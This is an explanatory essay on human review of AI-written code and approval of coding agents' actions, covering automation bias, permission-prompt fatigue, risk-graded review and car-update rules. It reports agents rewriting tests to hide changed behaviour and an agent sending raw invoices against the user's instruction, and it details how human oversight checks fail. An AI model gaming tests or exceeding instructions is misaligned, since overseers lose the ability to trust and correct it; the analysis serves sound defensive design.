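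- Code can pass its tests and still violate a requirement that nobody wrote down.
- Somebody has to understand a program in order to repair it.
- Somebody has to answer for it.
- Errors in software that moves cars or heats ovens can injure people.

A set of small experiments supports the premise about unwritten requirements that the oven timer illustrates. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), AI reviewers looked for one planted bug in each of five short functions. The share of reviews that caught the bug ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on how obscure the broken rule was. One function used the wrong method to interpolate a rate. All five AI reviews of it objected to an assumption about sorting instead and declared the function correct. A further experiment with four models from three families gave the same range. Five functions is a very small sample, but the pattern is to be expected,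 since a reviewer can't check code against a rule it doesn't know.

An engineer who has never worked on ovens would probably approve the timer change too. So this premise supports review by someone who knows the product, but gives little support to a rule that any colleague can review the code.

Programmers used to have to understand code to get far in changing it. *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (spinellis.gr) points out that a reviewer can now accept a change while wrongly believing they understand it, and that no test will reveal the misunderstanding. People overestimate how well they can explain even a device as simple as a can opener. Machine-written code makes this overconfidence worse because it looks plausible when it is wrong.

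An agent can often repair code that an agent wrote and explain it to anybody who asks. A person still needs to understand the code when a repair fails during an outage, or when two agents explain the code differently and somebody has to decide which explanation is right.

A more awkward objection is that people can approve a change without understanding it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations with AI projects. By June 2026, human reviewers were writing 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes as they had on changes in early 2024. Comments on other changes had also fallen, to 46% of the early 2024 rate. Comments are only a rough sign of understanding. To check understanding, a company could ask the approver to predict what the code will do in a case the tests don't cover.

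Research at Concordia University seems to show the harm in not understanding code. Lewis, in *AI code lasts longer than human code, new study finds*, reports that the study tracked more than 200,000 pieces of code in 201 open-source projects. Developers modified AI-written code 15.4% less often than human code, but 26.3% of the changes to AI-written code were bug fixes, compared with 23% for human code. Lewis concludes that AI code appears to contain more hidden bugs, which remain because nobody feels responsible for the code.

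For every 100 modifications to human code, 23 are fixes. An equal amount of AI code would get about 85 modifications, of which 22 are fixes. Developers fixed both kinds about equally often but made fewer other changes to the AI code, such as improving or extending it. This fits the idea that people avoid code they don't feel is theirs, but it isn't evidence that AI code has more bugs.

The premise that someone must be responsible for the code is the hardest to dispute. Besides legal liability, a company needs someone it can call when the program fails at three in the morning. But a person can be responsible for a program without having read every line, just as a factory manager is responsible for the factory's products without having inspected each one.

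Reports about Amazon show how easily people treat a sign-off as proof that code has been checked. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that, after several outages, Amazon would require senior engineers to sign off AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Amazon denied having such a requirement and said that only one of the incidents involved AI and none involved AI-written code. Whether or not Amazon had this requirement, requiring a sign-off makes the senior engineer responsible for a change without giving them more time to review it. Reviewing thirty such changes a day at ten minutes each would take five hours.

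If a mistake can injure someone, that raises *H*, the harm from a mistake in the formula from the first section. Engineers can restore yesterday's version of a website within minutes, but they can't undo a fire or send corrected software to an oven that has lost its internet connection. This is a good reason to check such software more carefully, but it doesn't establish that having a person read the code is the best way to do it. A thermal cut-out that works without software protects the kitchen from many bugs that no reviewer would find. Review can also prolong a danger, because cars keep driving with a braking fault while the update that fixes it waits in the queue.

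### When output outgrows the reviewers

Opponents of compulsory review can accept much of this and still argue that people can no longer do the reviewing. Their best evidence is *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of a mid-sized software company whose technology chief set a target in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The researchers examined 196,212 pull requests and the output of 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. They compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and used colleagues whose AI use had not changed to remove company-wide trends.

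Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and doubled after about nine months of use. The number of human reviewers grew much more slowly than the number of pull requests.

| Measure | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 1 | 3.1 times as many |
| Reviewers | 1 | 1.5 times as many |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
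| Pull requests with an AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month but approved roughly twice as many pull requests without comment. The total number of pull requests tripled and the share with no human review rose from 11% to 32%, so the number with no human review rose roughly ninefold.

Yet the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change (*reverts*) did not rise. Reverts per developer rose to 1.4 times the earlier number, but output rose more, to 1.8 times. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These findings are evidence against the fear that less review means a sudden collapse in quality.

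This result is weaker evidence that review was useless, because He and colleagues had no data on outages or unnoticed defects. For example, nobody would revert a faulty change to the oven timer until someone found that the oven had run all weekend. The company may also have used AI more for safer changes. *Agentic Code Review* (2026), an essay by an engineer who works with agents, quotes a much less encouraging finding from Faros AI that incidents per pull request more than tripled as teams moved from low to high use of AI. Faros sells services to engineering teams and profits from such worries. Still, the two results don't strictly conflict, since a team can have more incidents without reverting a larger share of its changes.

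The bottleneck also appears outside this company. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools. Developers who had adopted every kind of tool, up to agents that work alone, made 180% more commits. They wrote about 17 times as many lines of code and opened 2.5 times as many pull requests, but published only 30% more releases.

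Demirer and colleagues attribute the drop to the human work that remains after the code is written, including review. In their model, extra code is such a poor substitute for this work that even unlimited code would raise releases by only a limited amount. But they did not observe the reviewing, and a project that releases monthly may put more into each release. If they are right, dropping human review would speed up releases considerably, so companies have a strong reason to try it.

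### What an unrevised merge means

Reviewers who still look at agents' work often ask for no changes. Lewis reports that researchers at the Nara Institute of Science and Technology examined 1,664 merged agent pull requests from 197 open-source projects and found that 75% were merged without revision. An earlier study, *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), found that project maintainers merged about 84% of 567 pull requests written with Claude Code, and that 55% of the merged ones were unmodified.

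A change may be merged without revision because the code was good or because the reviewer was careless, so the 75% figure is not proof of rubber-stamping. A sample of merged changes also leaves out those that reviewers rejected outright, where review had its largest effect.

Some machine-written changes are merged with visible flaws. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) reports automatic code checker results for 239 merged changes in which agents had reorganised code. In 54% of them, the agent had added at least one new problem. Many of the problems such checkers report are matters of style, so few of these would hurt anybody, and a machine can catch them before a person reviews the code.

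Studies disagree on whether people are reviewing agents' work less. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found that in mid-2025 more than half of the merged agent pull requests in their sample of public projects had no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human code, but at the company that He's team studied, the share without review was rising. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites research on agents' pull requests from 2025 in which 61.4% had no human review.

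Part of the disagreement is about who counts as the author. Agarwal's team found that for 40% of agent pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had set the agent to work. The equivalent figure for human pull requests was 21.5%. *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes another dataset, in which a single developer read, corrected and merged the agent's code in 78.9% of cases. That developer is an independent reviewer if the agent counts as the author, but if the developer is the author and the agent a tool, nobody has independently reviewed the code. Agarwal and colleagues show that this choice alone determines whether agents' code gets more or less independent review than human code.

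For the oven timer, it is safer to treat the developer as the code's author, because someone who asked for longer extensions will check whether the extensions are longer and find that they are.

Reviewers may be working harder on the changes they do read. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code. A study by He and colleagues found no extra rounds, but AI-written changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge.

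### Tests, AI reviewers, proofs and staged release

Opponents of human review also argue that machines can check code better than tired people can. Kayvon Beykpour, a founder of the AI review company Macroscope, predicts that "soon, human engineers will review close to zero pull requests". Lewis supports this with the history of compilers, which translate code into machine instructions. In the 1950s programmers checked a compiler's output line by line, but they stopped once they trusted compilers.

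| Check | Would it catch the missing four-hour limit? |
|---|---|
| The existing tests | No |
| An AI reviewer that sees only the code | Perhaps, if it questions why the limit was there |
| An AI reviewer with the list of safety requirements | Probably |
| A proof that no remote program exceeds four hours | Yes, because no valid proof would exist |
| Release to 1% of ovens first | Probably not in time |

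Tests take little effort to run and stay just as thorough when repeated, but an agent that can change the code can usually change the tests too. *Agentic Code Review* warns of agents that alter a program's behaviour and then rewrite the test to match, and advises people to read changes to tests more carefully than changes to code. If there had been a test for the oven's four-hour limit, the agent might have deleted it as outdated. A company can prevent this by requiring a separate approval for any change to a safety test.

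AI reviewers can catch many defects that automatic checks miss. In *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026), researchers planted 65 defects in copies of their scientific software and added 69 changes without defects for comparison. Automatic checks stopped 18 of the defects. The best AI reviewer rejected 46 of the remaining 47, citing the planted defect as its reason in 44 cases. The weakest model caught 31 of the 47.

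The best reviewer also rejected 40 of the 69 sound changes. Most of its objections to them identified real weaknesses, so the rejections were not all wasted, but each one required another attempt and another review. In the terms of the first section, *d* was 0.98 and *f* was 0.58. If one change in 20 contained a harmful defect, this reviewer would be worth having only if a harmful defect were more than about 11 times as bad as a needless rejection. That is clearly true for an oven's heating control but may not be for the colour of a button in the app. The experiment had no human reviewers, so it doesn't show whether people would have done better or worse. It also tested only the kinds of defect that researchers thought to plant.

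*Agentic Code Review* describes an engineer who ran four AI reviewers on 146 pull requests. Of the 617 places they flagged in the code, 93.4% were flagged by only one tool, and none by all four. The essay takes this as a reason to use more than one reviewer, which is fair, but so little overlap may also mean that many defects remain, even after a long list of findings. For example, if two reviewers search independently and each finds 20 real defects, with only two in common, the usual estimate is that the code contains about 200 defects, of which they have missed 162. The estimate is too high if the tools look for different kinds of problem, as these did, and many of the flagged places may not have been defects.

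A machine-checked proof gives a stronger guarantee than any test because it covers every possible input. The manufacturer would state a property, such as "after a remote start, the oven is off within 240 minutes unless someone touches it", and a proof checker would accept new code only with a valid proof that the property holds, however many extensions the app sends.

Proofs also bear on the comparison with compilers. In 2011 researchers at the University of Utah fed random programs to a range of C compilers and found errors in every one. In CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof, the wrong translations came from parts that the proof didn't cover. But compilers are unusually well suited to proof because the programming language defines what each program should do. A request like "Let people extend their roast" comes with no such definition. Somebody has to decide that the four-hour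 limit is a property worth proving, and that person needs the same knowledge as a good reviewer, but has much less to read because a list of safety properties is far shorter than the code.

With staged release, a company sends an update to a few users, watches for trouble and withdraws it if necessary. This works well for faults that show quickly and do little harm, such as a page that won't load. Suppose the manufacturer sends the new timer to 10,000 of its million ovens. Their owners start them by phone twice a week, and after one start in 10,000 the oven runs past four hours. This would happen to two ovens a week, and both would report a normal program. The manufacturer would probably see nothing unusual and update the rest, leading to about 200 such cases a week.

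### Matching review to risk

A person's time is best spent where a mistake would be expensive. *Agentic Code Review* proposes an automatic check and a glance for a change to a setting, and for a change to payments a full set of tests, two different AI reviewers, a security check and a person who owns that system. An oven manufacturer could grade changes like this:

| Change | Automatic checks | Human review |
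|---|---|---|
| Wording of a message in the app | Tests | Spot checks |
| New baking program within existing limits | Tests and AI review | A colleague reads the summary and the settings |
| Timer, heating or remote commands | The same, plus safety tests the agent can't edit | An engineer who knows the hazards reads every line |
| The safety limits themselves | The same, plus a proof or a trial on a real oven | Two people, one from outside the team |

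The grade has to depend on which part of the program the change touches. The agent's own description of a change is a bad guide, and so is the change's size, because the timer change was a single line. GitHub can enforce such grades by requiring named people to approve changes to particular files.

A reviewer with two hours a day and 40 changes has three minutes for each. If the changes are graded by risk and four are high-risk, the reviewer can spend 20 minutes on each of those and still have about a minute for each of the others. But somebody may grade a change too low. Reading a random sample of the low-risk changes helps to catch such mistakes, though if a reviewer reads 50 and finds no dangerous one, up to about 6% of the rest could still be dangerous.

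Few open-source projects seem to grade changes by risk. *LGTM Characteristics of Auto Merged LLM based Agentic PRs* (2026) found that the agent changes projects merge automatically are smaller and more focused. But projects tended to merge either all agents' changes automatically or none, and the more mature ones preferred none. Projects in *On Autopilot?* (2026) did something close to the opposite of grading by risk, approving AI-assisted changes from people with little ownership of the code faster, and with less scrutiny, than those from core members.

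AI can help reviewers decide where to look. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers used it to understand pull requests or guide their review, 25% to decide which parts of a change to look at first, and 13% to choose between pull requests. The results don't suggest that these uses solve the problem of volume. In *What to Cut?*, Watanabe, Shirai and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict which functions reviewers will delete. Given one function that reviewers deleted and one that they kept, it ranks the deleted one higher about 87% of the time. That could save a reviewer from studying code that will soon be deleted. It would not help with the timer, where the problem was that the agent had already removed a limit.

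Some engineers put their effort in before the code is written. *Agentic Code Review* describes Kun Chen, a former Meta engineer who ships about 40 pull requests a day alone and has largely stopped reviewing them. Chen writes detailed plans, has 20 to 30 agents work from them and runs an automatic check before merging. A plan for the oven would have prevented the error only if it had mentioned the four-hour limit. Chen has no large team and no decade-old system to maintain, so the method may not suit a company whose products are in a million kitchens.

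### Software updates for cars

Carmakers have graded software by risk for years. ISO 26262, the industry's standard for functional safety, sorts safety functions into four grades, from A to D. It strongly recommends a formal inspection of the code for grades B to D, and a less formal walk-through for grade A.

A separate regulation, UNECE's Regulation No 156, covers updates to cars that people already own. It requires the manufacturer to have an audited process for updates. Before each one, the manufacturer must assess and record whether it affects any system that the authorities have approved, and whether it adds, alters or disables a function defined in legislation. If the update affects an approved system, the manufacturer must go back to the approval authority. If an installation fails, the car must return to the previous version or a safe state.

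An equivalent of the timer error would be an update that accidentally removes the limit on how long a driver can look away. Under Regulation 156, the manufacturer would have to ask explicitly whether the update changes that limit, however the agent described the update. This would catch the error only if the person or program answering knows the code well enough to see that the update affects the limit.

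China has a similar mandatory standard, GB 44496-2024, which has applied to new types of vehicle since January 2026. Manufacturers must also register an online update with the industry ministry before sending it out. Under a February 2025 notice from the ministry and the market regulator, they must test and validate updates, and have the car's approval changed first if an update alters its main technical parameters. A manufacturer that uses an update to fix a safety defect must register a recall. New driver-assistance systems will also have to pass the track tests and other checks in GB 47955-2026.

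These update rules focus on what the car does and what the manufacturer can document. They don't require a person to read the changed lines, which suits a regulator, who could not read them all either. But track tests, like the oven's tests, cover only the situations that somebody chose, so they can all miss a fault that appears after four hours of driving or only when the phone connection drops.

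The owner often takes the last step in a car's software update by tapping "install". Under Regulation 156, the manufacturer must tell the owner about an update before the car installs it, including what it is for and how it changes the car's functions. The owner can choose a convenient time but cannot check the software, and must rely on the people and programs that checked it.

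## When approval becomes automatic, and how to design the request

A car owner who taps "install" cannot check the new software. But people also approve things they could have checked. Since the 1990s, psychologists have measured how often this happens, at first in simulated cockpits.

### Instructions that contradicted the gauges

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students used a simple flight simulation. They kept a symbol on a moving target while responding to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half of them had a computer aid that announced events and told them what to do. The researchers warned them that the aid could be wrong but said the gauges were always right. The aid then failed to announce six events and gave six false instructions.

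Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the six unannounced events, while those with it missed 2.44. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six false instructions, about two thirds, although the correct gauges were on the same screen. Yet they handled more events correctly overall, 89 out of 100 compared with 84 for the other group, because the aid was usually right.

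Skitka tried several remedies with another 144 students. Adding a second crew member did not change how many false instructions they followed, nor did displaying the word "Verify" with each instruction or telling them that they must verify. Students who had automation bias explained to them beforehand followed an average of 2.59 of six false instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. That is still more than two in five, and the explanation did not help them notice unannounced events.

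Professional pilots did no better in a more realistic simulator. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), almost all of them shut down an engine after a false fire message, although they knew of five other indicators they could check. Afterwards they said the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that making pilots accountable for their performance did not significantly change it. Pilots who already felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors, but this may be because conscientious people are more likely both to feel accountable and to check carefully. Pilots also tended to "remember" confirming signs that had not been there, so asking an approver afterwards whether they checked is not a reliable test.

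### Wrong advice from AI

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave reasoning questions to 1,372 people, many of whom could ask a chatbot for help. They had secretly set the chatbot to be right on some questions and wrong on others. In the first of three experiments, access to the chatbot raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when the chatbot was right and lowered accuracy by 15 points when it was wrong. Across all three experiments, people accepted faulty answers 73.2% of the time and overruled them 19.7% of the time, according to Slashdot's *'Cognitive Surrender' Leads AI Users To Abandon Logical Thinking, Research Finds*.

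A 20-cent bonus and immediate feedback raised people's rate of rejecting faulty advice from 20% to 42%, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. Most approval steps can't give immediate feedback. An engineer who approves a bad change, for example, may not find out for weeks.

Medical training only partly protects doctors from being misled by wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan in which doctors could choose to consult a language model. One group received wrong advice on three of six cases. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, its diagnostic accuracy was 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the group that received only correct advice. If the whole difference came from the three cases with wrong advice, accuracy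 on those cases was about 23 points lower.

The largest effect comes from a 2023 study, reviewed in *Augmentation or erosion?*, of 27 radiologists who believed an AI product was suggesting a category for each mammogram. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Radiologists would probably soon stop trusting a real product that was wrong so often.

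Other experiments found much less automation bias. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts abandoned a correct judgement because of wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or 7%. Time pressure made the resulting errors larger but no more frequent. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public switched to a wrong answer in 9% of trials, and West Point military cadets did so in 3.9%. Both groups more often made the opposite mistake of rejecting good advice.

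The figures are low partly because of how the researchers counted. The 560 pathology assessments include those in which the AI was right, so the experts accepted more than 7% of the wrong advice. People in both experiments also gave their own answer before they saw the machine's, which may have made them less likely to accept wrong advice. Expertise may matter too. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found weak or no automation bias in studies where experts did tasks from their own work, and suggests that hired online participants had little reason to check.

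### The fiftieth permission prompt

Participants in most of these experiments make no more than a few dozen judgements, while a coding agent may ask its user for permission hundreds of times a day. People stop responding to a signal that recurs without consequence, an effect psychologists call *habituation*. For example, people tend to accept consent dialogs on websites without reading them if they look like all the others.

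Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask by default before it ran a command or modified a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These rates alone prove little about whether approval was automatic, because a perfectly attentive user would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless.

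A better test is to give people a request they should refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. *Auto mode*, in which a second AI system checks each command, blocked 89% of the same commands.

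Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers were working on code that wasn't theirs, so they had less to lose than a developer with a real project. The true catch rate may well be higher. Still, the early 17% is as worrying as the later 5%. The testers had seen few prompts by that stage, so habituation explains the decline during a session but not the low starting rate.

A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of incidents in which agents mishandled files. In 80 of them the user had allowed actions without review, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information to judge the action. Incident reports can't show how often skipping review leads to harm. Experienced users approve fewer single steps but interrupt the agent more often, according to Digital Watch's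 *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*, so they still supervise it but rely more on overriding than on confirming.

### The rarer the error, the more people miss

People miss a larger share of the targets in a search when targets are rare, which researchers call the *low-prevalence effect*. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original finding, in which the share of targets that people missed rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates among professionals as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for airport baggage screeners.

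People miss rare targets partly because they stop looking sooner when they seldom find anything, and partly because their minds wander. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people and attribute most of the misses to mind wandering (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*).

Adding reviewers doesn't always help. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) studied people who label data for AI systems. In one condition, where 10% of the items were positive, individuals missed more than half of them, and combining more judgements did not reduce the misses. This is because majority voting doesn't help when each reviewer misses most errors. If three reviewers each miss 60% of errors independently, a majority of them misses 65%. If any one of them can block the action, an error gets through only when all three miss it, which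 happens 22% of the time.

This evidence comes from visual search and labelling, and nobody seems to have measured the same curve for permission prompts. If it carries over, people will get worse at reviewing an agent's actions as the agent improves.

### What an approval step is worth

The formula in the first section left out the time that checking takes. Suppose that a share *p* of proposed actions is harmful, that the person catches a share *h* of those (*d* in the first section) and that each harmful action causes a loss *L* (*H* there). The approval step then prevents an average loss of *p* × *h* × *L* per action. It is worthwhile if

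*p* × *h* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *C*,

where *c* is the cost of one check, *f* is the share of good actions that the person wrongly refuses and *C* is the cost of each such refusal.

The table compares two agents, with invented figures. The second makes a tenth as many errors, and its users have become less watchful.

| | First agent | Better agent |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful proposals (*p*) | 5% | 0.5% |
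| Share the person catches (*h*) | 80% | 30% |
| Harmful actions the person prevents, as a share of all actions | 4% | 0.15% |
| Harmful actions that go ahead, as a share of all actions | 1% | 0.35% |

The better agent is almost three times as safe, even with an inattentive supervisor. If the supervisor caught nothing, 0.5% of actions would go wrong, half as many as with the earlier agent and its supervisor. But the supervisor now catches errors in only 0.15% of actions, down from 4%.

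Suppose a check takes 20 seconds of somebody's time at €60 an hour, or €0.33. If the person also wrongly refuses 2% of good actions, at €2 each, the check costs about €0.37 per action. If a mistake costs €200, the check prevents an average loss of €8 per action with the first agent but only €0.30 with the better one, so it is no longer worth having for the better agent. If a mistake costs €50,000, such as the loss of a customer database, the check still prevents an average loss of €75 per action with the better agent. The check breaks even when a mistake costs about €9 with the first agent and about €250 with the better one.

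So as agents improve, it makes sense to keep asking for approval when a mistake would do serious harm and to stop asking when it would do little. But this calculation doesn't account for the number of actions. A household or company that trusts the better agent may give it far more to do. At 1,000 actions a day, the better agent would take 3.5 harmful ones, compared with one for the first agent at 100.

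### Asking less often

The obvious remedy for approval fatigue is to ask for approval less often and choose more carefully when to ask. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

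| Who decided when to ask | Average number of prompts | Overreaching requests that people approved |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody: the assistant asked about every action | 18 | 40.3% |
| An AI model, which let eight routine actions through | 10 | 46.1% |
| The user, through four standing rules set in advance | 10.9 | 66.8% |

Fewer prompts did not make people more careful. When the AI model screened requests, seven of the ten remaining prompts were for overreaching actions, so a low share of overreaching requests can't explain the result either. Many people may not have minded the actions. For example, 88% of those who saw every request let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which most travellers would consider helpful.

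The standing rules settled few decisions in advance, because people chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules. They then approved more of the requests that came up, possibly because setting rules made them feel protected, though Yan did not test that. Participants spent only about two minutes in total making decisions, which is too short for fatigue to set in. Fewer prompts might still help over a working day, as the decline among Anthropic's testers suggests.

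When a system asks for approval only in some cases, people may take the absence of a request as a sign that all is well. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found a similar problem with AI advice. Withholding the advice when the AI was uncertain reduced the harm from automation bias overall, but people wrongly passed more cases as clear (false negatives).

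### Showing what the action will do

A prompt that shows only the command "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever is in that file. Even a clear description of one step may not be enough. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file and asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that the file contains raw invoices.

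Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them forbidden by the user's instructions, and compared four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
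| The same facts, with the combined consequence in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Stating the consequence reduced unsafe approvals by about 8 more percentage points, but with only 20 people per group, that difference could be due to chance. When a violation depended on several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 requests whether or not the prompt stated the consequence.

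The fullest prompt takes an extra 17 seconds. With it, people catch 31 percentage points more of the forbidden requests than with the short description, but they also wrongly refuse 6 points more of the legitimate ones. In the model, at the same invented prices, the extra time is worth it if approving a harmful request costs more than about €26 when 5% of requests are harmful, or about €260 when 0.5% are. The real thresholds are probably higher, because half the requests in the experiment were forbidden, and people would catch a smaller share if such requests were rare.

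*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that prompts should also show whether the user can undo the action. This is sensible because it tells people which requests need the most attention, but the suggestion is based on what practitioners said rather than on a test.

### Making approval more than a click

A button that is always in the same place lets people approve by reflex. A designer could instead require an action that depends on the request, such as typing the name of the folder the agent would delete. Nobody seems to have tested this on agents' requests.

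The closest evidence, from visual search, is mixed. In one experiment, people had to pick the item that most resembled the target instead of answering "present" or "absent", and the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare, disappeared. But when other researchers added a second step asking whether the chosen item really was a target, the effect came back. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) describe both results in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. Similarly, someone who has to type a folder's name before deleting it may read the name and still approve the deletion without thinking.

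The effort each answer takes also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment with 2,784 people, who corrected fewer of an AI system's mistakes when correcting them took extra work. A prompt that lets people approve with one key but requires a written reason for refusing therefore encourages approval. Having them type a name to approve is at least better, because it puts the extra effort on approving.

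Delays have worked poorly. Becker and colleagues report that a forced wait before answering did not eliminate the low-prevalence effect, and that showing people which parts of the image they had not yet looked at did not help either. A delay gives people time to check but no reason to, and after the tenth five-second wait they may be looking at another window. A delay could still prevent accidental clicks.

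### Planting errors

Airports in many countries insert images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and tell the screener immediately afterwards that it was a test. Becker's team tried something similar with 102 students, who looked for a letter T among Ls. Only 10% of the ordinary images contained a T. When the researchers mixed 50 extra images containing a T into 250 ordinary ones, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary images, with no increase in false alarms.

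Later experiments suggest that planting targets works because people come to expect more of them, and that the planted targets must closely resemble the real ones. This is a serious limitation for agents, because planting obviously destructive commands might teach users to look for those and overlook an ordinary file being sent to the wrong person. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not make screening more sensitive than having two people read each image.

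Planted errors also measure *h*, whether or not they improve attention. A company normally knows how many requests its staff approve but not how many harmful ones they would catch, and without that figure it can't tell whether its approval step is useful. Anthropic's experiment in effect gave each person one planted error. A company could plant one harmful request in every few hundred and make sure that approving it runs nothing.

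### Approving actions in groups

Some agents ask the user to approve a whole plan instead of each step. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of single permission requests. This suggests that people read plans more carefully, although they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, and few rejections may involve danger. No published experiment seems to compare how many harmful actions people catch in plans with how many they catch in single requests.

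Grouping is easiest to defend for reversible actions. Auto mode lets the agent edit files inside the project folder without a check, because developers can see and reverse those edits later. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that "always allow" settings reduce fatigue but quietly widen what the agent may do. A group can also hide a harmful combination. For example, copying invoices into a file and sending a file to the auditor might each count as low-risk, but together they do what the user forbade.

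### Can a poor check be worse than none?

An approval step that catches few errors takes time and, critics argue, can also make everyone else less careful, including the developers who count on it to catch their agent's mistakes.

In the model, a little carelessness can be enough for an approval step to increase harm. Suppose that 0.5% of proposals are harmful without an approval step, and that the step would catch 30% of the harmful ones. If adding the step raises the harmful share above 0.71%, more harm gets through than before. With a catch rate of 13.6%, like that of Anthropic's testers, the share only has to rise above 0.58%. With a catch rate of 80%, it would have to rise above 2.5%, five times its original level.

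Nobody appears to have measured how much an approval step changes how careful developers are. The closest evidence is from Skitka's experiment with students. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility made more errors, but this is only a correlation. However, the experimenters decided who received the aid, so the imperfect aid itself must have made students less careful, causing them to overlook 2.44 events on average instead of 0.18.

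The same experiment supports the best reply, because the students with the aid still did better overall. Its correct announcements helped them more than their loss of care hurt them. But that reply depends on the aid being good, as this one was in getting 88 of the 100 events right, and a check that catches one error in seven is still unreliable.

Removing a poor check is only safe if something better replaces it, since developers won't necessarily become more careful once it is gone. In Anthropic's test, auto mode missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers had refused just six of those. Also asking a person about every command would have cut the misses by about 5%, and a slightly less careful design of the automatic check would cancel that out. For high-stakes changes to the systems customers use, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves.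 These reviewers would get a few requests with a large *L*, for which asking is worthwhile under the model if they read the requests more carefully than the testers did.

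## Who is liable when the person had the final action

An approval step also affects who gets the blame. In assisted driving, the basic rule is that the driver stays responsible. UNECE applies this rule whether the driver or the car starts a manoeuvre, reasoning that Level 2 systems cannot deal with every situation and may not recognise some conditions at all.

Chinese authorities take the same position. In July 2025 the Ministry of Public Security said that the systems then on sale were not automated driving and that the driver bears final responsibility. Police in Jiangxi applied this rule when they blamed the driver whose car had stopped itself on an expressway.

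The rule is also practical, because an injured person knows to claim against the driver, who usually has insurance. But UNECE's regulation covers the approval of cars, while national courts decide lawsuits and can hold both a driver and a manufacturer responsible for the same crash.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest operator can take the blame despite having had little control, which protects the technology's reputation. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

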